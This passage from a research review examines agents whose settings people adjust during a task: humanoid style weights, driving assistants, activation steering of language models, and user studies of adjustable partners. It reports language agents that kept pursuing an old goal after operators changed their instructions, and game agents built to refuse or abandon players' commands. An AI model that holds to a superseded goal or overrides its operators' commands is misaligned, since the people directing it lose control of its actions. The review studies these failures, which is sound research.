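In MimicKit, combining the objectives later also reduced leakage, but by about 13% instead of 60%. Early combination lost its large advantage in responsiveness, and task scores were nearly equal. Early combination gave the robot a wider range of trade-offs in ProtoMotions but a narrower one in MimicKit. Huang and colleagues measure this range as the share of all possible combinations of the five scores that some tested setting matches or beats. In ProtoMotions it was 0.32 with rewards combined early and about 0.1 otherwise. In MimicKit, with a fixed direction, it was 0.24 with rewards combined early and 0.29 to 0.30 with the later methods. Leakage also depended more on the framework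 than on the method, since even the least leaky robot in MimicKit leaked more than the leakiest one in ProtoMotions.

A smaller test in a driving simulator gave worse results. With rewards combined early, changing one of nine preferences moved the other objectives almost eight times as much as its own (0.0216 against 0.0028). A preference affected its own objective more than the others only when the advantages were combined, and the difference was small.

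The reactive-steering tests come closest in this study to adjustment during a run. A humanoid trained on such changes seldom fell when given one or two new directions and speeds in ten seconds. The reward and the policy's inputs also differed, so the lower fall rates do not mean that turning makes a robot steadier. The leakage figures come from runs in which the style weights stayed fixed. The study did not measure whether a sudden change of direction disturbs the arm swing, or whether a sudden change in the arm-swing weight disturbs the walk.

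### Objectives that ignore their weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured something close to rank accuracy in three games. They ran a conditioned policy with 30 sets of weights, keeping each set fixed for whole episodes, and computed the rank correlation between each weight and the return on its objective. A correlation of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, and −1 means it always falls.

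For six of the nine objectives, the return clearly tended to rise with its weight, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.96. Two correlations were indistinguishable from zero. One of these was 0.06, for the reward for towers in a team battle game, so an operator could turn that weight up and see no consistent effect. The remaining correlation, for an objective in Snake, was −0.66, so that return tended to fall as its weight rose. These agents were the best of 30 trained for each game, judged by how well they played and by their return at equal weights, so another of the 30 might have followed its weights more closely.

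The usual benchmarks for multi-objective agents can miss such faults. One of them, expected utility, takes the best result in the agent's collection for each preference, whether or not the agent would produce that result on request. In the battle game, an ordinary agent with no preference input scored 2.31 on this measure, while the adjustable one scored 1.69. A designer who chose by this benchmark would pick the agent that cannot be adjusted. Rank correlation would prevent that, but it uses only each objective's own weight, so it does not measure leakage.

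### A driver who changes plan

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of a person's intent changing during a run. Its assistant, Dream2Assist, adds its own steering and throttle to the driver's in a simulated racing car. To help, it has to infer whether the driver wants to overtake the car in front or stay behind it. This is shared autonomy, so the driver doesn't set the assistant's aim directly, but the assistant still has to switch to the opposite aim at speed. It had trained only with synthetic drivers who kept the same intention throughout.

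At a random moment in each test, the researchers replaced the synthetic driver with an equally well-trained one that had the opposite intention. They ran 50 such episodes in each direction. In their example episodes, the assistant identified the driver's intention correctly more than 90% of the time before the change. Its accuracy then dropped sharply and took four to eight seconds to recover. The simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so the assistant made about 40 to 80 decisions while it was often wrong about the driver's intention. A car at 30 m/s covers 120 to 240 metres in that time.

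Dream2Assist still helped weaker drivers more than an assistant that did not infer intentions. They made more progress along the track and had fewer collisions when they switched to overtaking. Skilled drivers did well with the other assistant, which interfered less. It is hard to tell how much harm the delay itself caused. No real drivers used the system, and a synthetic driver trained to stay behind might take over when the car was already alongside its opponent, a situation it had never practised, and crash even if the assistant did nothing to cause it.

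Recognising a driver's intention was also not enough for an assistant to steer well. In a test where intentions stayed fixed, DeCastro and colleagues tried a simpler assistant that regularly steered drivers off the track, even though it had identified intentions as accurately in training as the more complex one, scoring 98%.

A robot that is told its new task in words does not have to infer what the person wants, but it may still carry on with the old task. *DeRail* tested switches between ten tasks in one scene. A robot arm began one task and received the instruction for another after 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. The tests covered all 90 ordered pairs of tasks, and the best method completed 35.4% of the switches. Only completing the new task counted as success, so a failure could mean that the arm finished the old task, knocked something over or got stuck between the two tasks. An engineer would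 need a different remedy for each.

### Turning up the strength in a language model

Language models offer a control that works much like a slider. In activation steering, a researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activity, for example by subtracting its average activity on calm passages from its average on stormy ones. While the model runs, a program adds

strength × direction

to the activity at chosen layers. The model's parameters stay the same, and a person can choose a new strength at any time.

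Steering a model too strongly can make its output incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts, with the strength fixed for each full set. Another language model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as coherent.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|
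| 1 | 313 of 313 (100%) | 94 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 (20%) | 26 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 (1%) | 4 |

Some of the failed answers contained little except repeated formatting markers. Cao and colleagues warn against reading these as refusals. A model that produces gibberish can pass a test that checks only for unwanted behaviour.

Strength values do not carry over from one control to another. For the results in the table, the researchers added the direction at 16 layers. When they used a different direction at only four layers, all 313 answers were coherent at strength 3. A designer who wants to cap the strength therefore has to find the cap for each combination of direction and layers by checking the output.

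A change of setting can also be harder to reverse than to make. For an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, steered a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, between calm and stormy prose. They tried 224 combinations of layer and strength, starting from both calm and stormy passages of the book. The model moved easily from calm to storm, but moving from storm to calm was harder, although they tried the same strengths in both directions. The strength was fixed within each continuation, but the text before it was often in the opposite style, so the test resembles the first moments after a switch. An operator of such a model could not assume that the steering strength that made a change would also be enough to undo it.

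The same study also varied the target during long runs to follow the rise and fall of the storm in the novel. In these runs, the model wrote 150 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time and continued from its own output. One method, static steering, picked a single strength for each target. Another, adaptive steering, generated eight candidates at different layers and strengths and kept the one whose measured storminess was closest to the target.

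| Method | Correlation with the target | Passages judged degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | not given | 50% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

The correlation of 0.96 overstates how well adaptive steering works, because the same measure chose the passages and scored them. When the artist behind the project rated a sample without knowing the targets, the correlation was 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for instructions in the prompt. Steering therefore works, but more of the text degenerates, for example by drifting away from the story, becoming incoherent or lapsing into the manner of a chatbot, such as giving out crisis hotline numbers in the middle of a storm. The chatbot lapses occurred almost only under steering, so they are a clear case of leakage. Rejecting degenerate candidates cut their share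 by half to two-thirds in the tests with the longest memory of earlier text, but the correlation with the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

Degenerate text also tended to continue once it had started, and resetting the strength to zero does not delete what the model has already written. With no attempt at correction, the model's next passage was clean 82% of the time when the preceding ten were clean, but only 28% of the time when all ten were degenerate.

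### When a language agent's goal changes

Operators sometimes change a language model agent's goal partway through a task with many steps. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a change in a trading game. An agent spent 15 steps investing for profit. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt, its standing instructions, to minimising emissions and ran it for ten more steps. Messages in the game pushed against whichever goal was active. An agent counted as having switched if, on average, more than about 80% of its portfolio went to the new goal.

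Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new one at once, and the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually did too. Almost every agent either switched fully or kept the old goal, like the cart with its two plans. Each model had only ten runs, so even ten failures out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 74%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

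Nobody told these agents that the goal had changed. The new text replaced the old, and below it was still a record of 15 steps in which the agent had done the opposite. An agent could have missed the change, or noticed it and given more weight to its own record. A message announcing the new goal might have produced a different result.

In a second experiment, agents were told from the start to pursue a temporary goal and return to their main one when they reached a threshold. This design, taken from *Technical Report* (2025), tests whether a temporary goal becomes an end in itself. In the new version, agents minimised emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then had to recognise for themselves that it was time to return to profit. The newer models consistently recognised this, and most came close to following the main goal afterwards. The notable exceptions were Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet,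 although Sonnet's reasoning version had coped well with the unannounced change.

Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, make the decisions during the temporary phase and for ten more steps before another model took over. When the temporary phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently managed to fully match its portfolio to the current goal within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones they had inherited. If a portfolio starts with 100 in green stocks and receives 10 at each step, an agent that invests every new payment correctly but sells nothing will still have half its money in green stocks after ten steps.

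These agents applied the new goal to new decisions but left the results of earlier decisions in place, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Spelling out that requirement mattered most for GPT-5-mini, which struggled without it but followed the goal consistently when it was included. Physical agents can raise the same question. If the cart is halfway through a fast overtaking manoeuvre when an operator asks for careful driving, someone has to decide whether it should finish or pull back.

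*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) takes a single recorded step, replaces the task with one for which the recorded action is wrong, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. It then samples five responses and measures how often the agent repeats the old action, a rate it calls source-action persistence. For example, the agent might still select the blue version of a product when the new task asks for red. The method checks that the new task can be completed from that step, so the agent cannot fail merely because the task is impossible. It also tracks the rate during training, which can show whether training makes an agent less sensitive to its instructions.

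### The causes these tests reach

Lack of practice is a plausible cause of several of these failures. The racing assistant had never trained with a driver who changed plan, and it lost several seconds when one did. The humanoids that had trained on new speeds and directions rarely fell. But no team trained the same agent both with and without changes during a run, so differences between the tasks may explain these results. The evidence on excessive strength is clearer, because Cao and colleagues changed only the strength, keeping the direction, layers and prompts the same, and the answers deteriorated badly. The trading agents and the degenerate prose suggest that lingering effects of the old setting are another cause, which the approaches above address less.

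Only Wei and colleagues varied the speed of switching, holding each target for one, four or sixteen passages, among other schedules. Their correlations varied by only about 0.01 across all the adaptive runs, so the speed seems to have mattered little. But their method picks each passage separately from eight candidates, which leaves little room for errors to build up from one switch to the next. None of the experiments alternated settings faster and faster until an agent failed, which is how an engineer would find the shortest safe dwell time.

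No experiment included an operator who changes the setting in response to what the agent has just done, so the experiments can't show whether the person and the agent would drive each other into oscillation. The agents also didn't learn during testing, so the results don't show whether an agent that learns from adjustments needs fewer of them over time or learns to avoid them.

One missing experiment would measure how long a change of style weights takes to settle and how many falls it adds. Huang and colleagues could start two copies of the same humanoid with the same weights, change one copy's weights after five seconds, and compare it with a third copy that had the new weights from the start. Falls in MimicKit are so rare that detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would take about 7,800 runs for each condition. This would still take little compute, because the simulator runs 256 robots at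 once and each condition would need 31 batches of ten simulated seconds.

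## Whether people gain from adjusting the agent

Letting people adjust an agent can be worthwhile even if this sometimes makes the agent unstable, as long as people benefit enough. They might get better results or simply like having a say in how the agent does its work. User studies provide much stronger evidence that people like the control than that it improves results, and these studies rarely count the agent's failures.

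### Control that people enjoy

In Sheidlower and colleagues' user study of ACORD, a robot arm painted over the outline of a house and then a heart. The arm followed the outline by itself, and the person influenced only the style of the brushstrokes. Each of the 23 participants tried three methods in a session of about 45 minutes. With the fixed policies, they picked one of six styles from example pictures before the arm started. With shared autonomy, they raised, lowered and tilted the brush with a controller, and the software treated the six styles as their possible goals. With ACORD, they had one slider for the brush's height and another for its angle, and could move both while the arm painted.

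Afterwards, 82% agreed that they had control over the robot with ACORD, compared with 73% for shared autonomy and 30% for the fixed policies. The difference between ACORD and shared autonomy was two people. Sheidlower and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. For the sense of control, the Bayes factor was over 6,000 when comparing ACORD with the fixed policies but only 2 when comparing it with shared autonomy, which is weak evidence.

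Participants also preferred ACORD to the fixed policies (83%, Bayes factor 17), although they found the fixed policies much less mentally demanding and much less work. The extra effort evidently didn't deter them during two short paintings, where style was the main appeal. Several said the fixed policies would be ideal for mass production.

People may like a control because they can change something or because it shows them what the agent is set to do. McDonald and Gonzalez separated these two reasons in Overcooked with 116 participants and three versions of the same Behavior Shaping partner. Before each round with the first version, participants chose whether to encourage, discourage or leave neutral each of two behaviours: putting onions in the pot, and plating and delivering dishes. The second version had random settings that participants could see but not change, and the third had random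 settings that they could not see. In each of two kitchens, participants played three rounds with every version and then chose one version for a final round. They earned a bonus for each dish.

After each round, participants rated the partner on a 21-step scale. The table gives the average difference in rating from the partner with hidden settings, adjusted for the score.

| Partner's settings | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
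|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Chosen by the participant | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Participants rated the partner as more predictable when they could see its settings, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Choosing the settings improved all three ratings. Each extra dish raised the ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment by about 1.2, so participants valued control slightly more than one extra dish per round. Most also chose the adjustable partner for the final round. In a separate experiment, 59 people played with two kinds of partner that had no visible controls, and they preferred the kind that led to higher scores.

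The benefit of control depended on how well the partner seemed to follow its settings. When it seemed to follow them about as well as average, control raised the effectiveness rating by 0.94 compared with visible but fixed settings. This advantage shrank by 0.18 for each point the partner scored below average on following its settings, so it would disappear at about five points below. A slider that does almost nothing, like the smoothness control on some of the humanoids in the previous section, may therefore please people no more than having no slider. However, these scores were the participants' own judgments, and someone who enjoyed a round may have scored the partner more generously.

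Players can also have goals that a team's score doesn't measure. In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reports from a survey that the game's players also want spectacular moments, a high personal rating and more resources. An agent trained only to win would ignore these goals unless someone could tell it about them.

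### Whether the work gets better

In the painting study, whether people improved performance by adjusting the brush depended on the measure. Sheidlower and colleagues first measured how much of the outline the paint covered. Participants who could adjust the brush covered more than the fixed policies, which painted slightly to one side of the line because the bristles dragged behind the arm. The researchers then shifted and rotated each painting to fit the outline as well as possible, which removes a steady offset, and measured again. This time the fixed policies did best. People had compensated for an error that the policy did not correct, but their paintings were less even.

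Some of this unevenness was intentional. With shared autonomy, a few participants lifted the brush off the paper and let the software bring it back down, which produced polka dots and left gaps in the outline. Some of the better coverage may not have been deliberate repair, since a broad stroke covers more of the line whatever the person intended. Neither measure includes failures of the arm, such as leaving its workspace. Counting them would have been useful because some ACORD users moved both sliders quickly to make single strokes, and rapid changes are a good test of stability.

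In Overcooked, participants often chose settings that did not score the highest. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. In a fourth, they were split between two combinations that both scored lower than the best one. Most participants made the obvious choice of encouraging everything only in Forced Coordination, where the partner has to do all the cooking and delivering.

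McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some performance for a partner with a clear job, whose behaviour they could predict. This is plausible, but participants had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations of settings, so many may not have known which was best. Participants also rated the adjustable partner as no more predictable than the one with visible, fixed settings. The ratings were adjusted for score, so they show that people liked having control at a given level of performance, not that control raised performance. The study did not measure breakdowns.

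Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let some people rewrite their partner's policy. They trained partners for the game Overcooked whose policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks on the kitchen that ends in probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could edit the tree after every round by adding or removing checks and changing the actions. Of the other four groups, one had a partner that retrained itself between rounds, one could look at the tree but not edit it, one played with the same tree without seeing it, and one played with a neural network that had trained with many different partners.

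In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the editors' scores rose significantly over the four rounds. Their best rounds were better than those of people who could only look at the tree or never saw it. Looking at the tree without editing it brought no measurable benefit. In the other kitchen, where players had to pass items over a barrier, no group improved significantly. The editors' scores fell after the first round and then recovered. Paleja and colleagues compare this dip to the friction in a newly formed human team, but the edits may have made the partner worse at first. They noticed the pattern only among the editors, which suggests the edits caused it, but ten people are too few to be sure.

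The neural network scored higher than all the tree-based partners in the kitchen with the barrier, although several editors beat its highest scores in the last two rounds. In the optional kitchen, its lead over the editors was not significant. But the network was stronger to begin with, having scored 403 and 295 with simulated partners in the two kitchens, while the unedited trees had scored 315 and 171. The comparison therefore shows what people lose by starting with a weaker partner they can edit, not whether editing helps. Nobody did very well in the optional kitchen, where two simple hand-written programs scored 408 by sharing ingredients.

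Editing also helped some people far more than others. Ratings of the editor's usability averaged 58 (standard deviation 28), and participants who already knew decision trees improved more in the optional kitchen. When the partner retrained itself, the software went back to the old tree if the new one was worse. The same rule could protect a person from a bad edit, but it would take several rounds to tell whether the edit or chance had lowered the score. The study measured scores, workload and opinions, but a low score can come from either a slow partner or one that is stuck.

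### Repairing a robot by talking to it

Spoken corrections produced larger gains. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) split control of a two-armed robot between two policies. The high-level policy chooses an instruction, such as "pick up the bag", every four seconds, and the low-level policy carries it out. A person who sees a mistake can say "stop" and then give another instruction, such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's choice. The researchers also recorded these corrections and trained the high-level policy on them, after which the robot worked alone. Each result comes from 20 attempts, and the gains are given in percentage points as a range from the smallest to the largest across the stages of a task.

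| Task and stages | Success without help | Gain with spoken corrections | Gain after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two and three items into a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Adding one, two and three ingredients to a snack mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Picking up a plate and sponge, then cleaning the plate | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

A gain of 15 points is only three attempts out of 20 and could easily be luck, unlike a gain of 50 points. The last column supports the claim that an agent can learn from adjustments and need fewer of them. Before this training, the high-level policy rarely produced a corrective instruction. Afterwards it produced instructions to open the gripper wider before trying again, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag. Most of the benefit therefore remained when nobody was correcting the robot, at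 least in bag packing and plate cleaning.

People were especially useful in situations missing from the robot's training, such as when a pen slid underneath the transparent bag. They could also step in before an irreversible mistake, such as pouring nuts onto the table. But they could only choose among things the low-level policy could do, and success remained far from perfect even when they did the choosing. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come mainly from the low-level policy.

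The operators had no background in computer science or robotics research, but they had recorded the robot's training demonstrations, so they probably knew better than a newcomer which instructions would work. The researchers did not survey them. The study measured whether the robot completed each stage, which doesn't distinguish a missed grasp from an erratic movement. The robot also stopped before it received a correction, so no new instruction arrived during a fast movement. A warehouse cart could also pause for every adjustment, but the trip would take longer.

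Well-meant corrections can also make a robot worse. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections until a robot arm's behaviour matched a preference chosen by the researchers, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The arm updated its estimate of the preference after every correction. It continued to perform well after learning the preference when it used the paper's own method, but with every comparison method its performance declined as corrections accumulated, because it kept adding irrelevant features to its estimate. An operator who sees the robot get worse will presumably correct it again, which would reduce its performance further.

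Some corrections are themselves faulty, as many were in the Q-OIL study described earlier. Participants controlled the arm's movements directly, which is harder than giving it an instruction such as "move left". A short list of spoken instructions or a slider with a limited range gives people fewer ways to help or do damage.

### Commands that an agent may refuse

Developers of game-playing agents have dealt with bad instructions by letting the agent decide which ones to follow. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built such a system for *Honor of Kings* in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*. A player drags a signal onto a map to propose a plan, such as coming to kill the dragon. Software turns the signal into a command that specifies a place, an event and a time limit. The agent estimates how much each command it has received would contribute to the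 team's success and carries out the best one.

Gao and colleagues warn that an agent which picks at random among its human teammates' commands could be disastrous for the team, because the same command can be right for one player and wrong for another. They set a time limit based on how long people need for such plans, about 80% of which are complete within 20 seconds. The agent keeps to its chosen command until the next round of communication, which works like a dwell time: a player who sends five signals in a row can't make the agent turn around five times. They report that the agents worked reasonably well with human teammates of different skill levels.

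*Towards Controllable Agent in MOBA Games with Generative Modeling* (2021) describes agents that can also reject unreasonable commands or abandon a command halfway through. The developers tested them with real players in online games, which is rare in this field. Teams with these agents won 76.7% of their games, compared with 75.5% for teams with a different kind of agent. A difference of that size would need about 9,700 games in each group to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two kinds of agent also differed in more than whether they took commands, so even if the difference is real, the commands may not have caused it.

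Refusing a player's command protects the team's performance but reduces the player's control. The Overcooked ratings suggest that people dislike a partner that departs from the settings they chose, and a player cannot easily tell a sensible refusal from a fault. A designer could reduce the annoyance by having the agent show which command it is following. Refusal is acceptable only for some commands; a cart, for example, should stop whenever it is told to.

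### Short sessions, low stakes and simulated people

Human studies from 2026 still rely on short encounters, and many test ready-made partners rather than controls for adjusting them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one game of Overcooked with each of six partners. They rated how well each partner adapted, whether it was consistent, and whether it was frustrating or got in their way. The 25 participants in *NestRL* (2026) spent about 15 minutes on the study. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had 38 people each play four 80-second games to test whether the agent's explanations helped. The 30 participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had sessions of about an hour.

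Robot studies can take longer but tend to involve fewer people. *BlenDAgger* (2026) analysed data from 14 participants who corrected a robot in two-hour sessions. They shared control of its movements but did not change its settings. Their ratings included how smooth the interaction felt and how willing they were to intervene.

Short sessions probably overstate some benefits of controls and understate others. A slider is new and fun for the first half hour, and participants in the painting study rated ACORD as more fun than the fixed policies. Someone who has to set it for every load in a warehouse may come to prefer the option that takes less effort. But people who edited decision trees were still improving in one kitchen when the study ended after four rounds, and with more practice they might have caught up with the neural network.

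The stakes were also low. A bad setting lost participants a few dishes or spoiled a painting, so they could experiment freely and had little reason to avoid a setting that occasionally failed. The existing studies don't show whether people would value control even more around a robot that could hurt them, or would leave its settings alone.

A team's score may not show how much people contribute. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which scores stayed level over repeated games because the agent could do most of the work alone. The human players were probably still learning, and the share of dishes they delivered changed even though the total did not. A control for adjusting the agent could likewise make a person much more useful without raising the score, or could have no effect while a strong agent keeps the score high.

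Researchers often avoid the cost of human studies by writing programs that act as users. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) uses scripted users to test ways of removing one person's corrections from a robot that learns online. In its simulated delivery task, one user wants the object just outside the area that counts as a successful delivery, so a robot that follows this user fails. This test is useful because researchers couldn't count on finding a volunteer with that preference. But the scripted users always intervene by the same rules, and in a second task, with a simulated arm, they succeed in 98% to 100% of episodes when they act themselves. Real people are slower and less consistent, so a method that works with scripted users may work poorly with them.

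*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI systems that adapt to people or that people adapt to. Only 11 observed people for more than one episode. Neither side adapted in 23 of the works, and the people and the system adapted to each other in seven. The review aimed to cover the variety of methods rather than find every study, so these proportions are only a rough guide to the field. It also found that researchers rarely specify how they check an adaptive system's updates before use or how they withdraw a bad one.

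The review cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which differ from moving a slider while a robot paints. The comparison is still a good standard because it tests whether the person added anything. By that standard, participants in the painting study improved coverage of the outline but reduced evenness. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend holding repeated sessions with the same partners and, in every session, comparing their joint performance with that of the better partner alone.

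One example of this approach is a shared work floor, where robots bring parts along an aisle to operators at fixed stations. Over months, workers learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on it, so the system has to monitor whether they have become complacent. A 45-minute study would miss this complacency even if it recorded every failure, because the workers would not yet have learned to rely on the robots.

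Safety precautions also keep participants away from some of the most important failures. In the study with typed corrections, people watched the robot in simulation because some of the comparison methods made the arm move erratically. This was the right decision, but it meant nobody had to choose a correction while standing next to an unstable arm.
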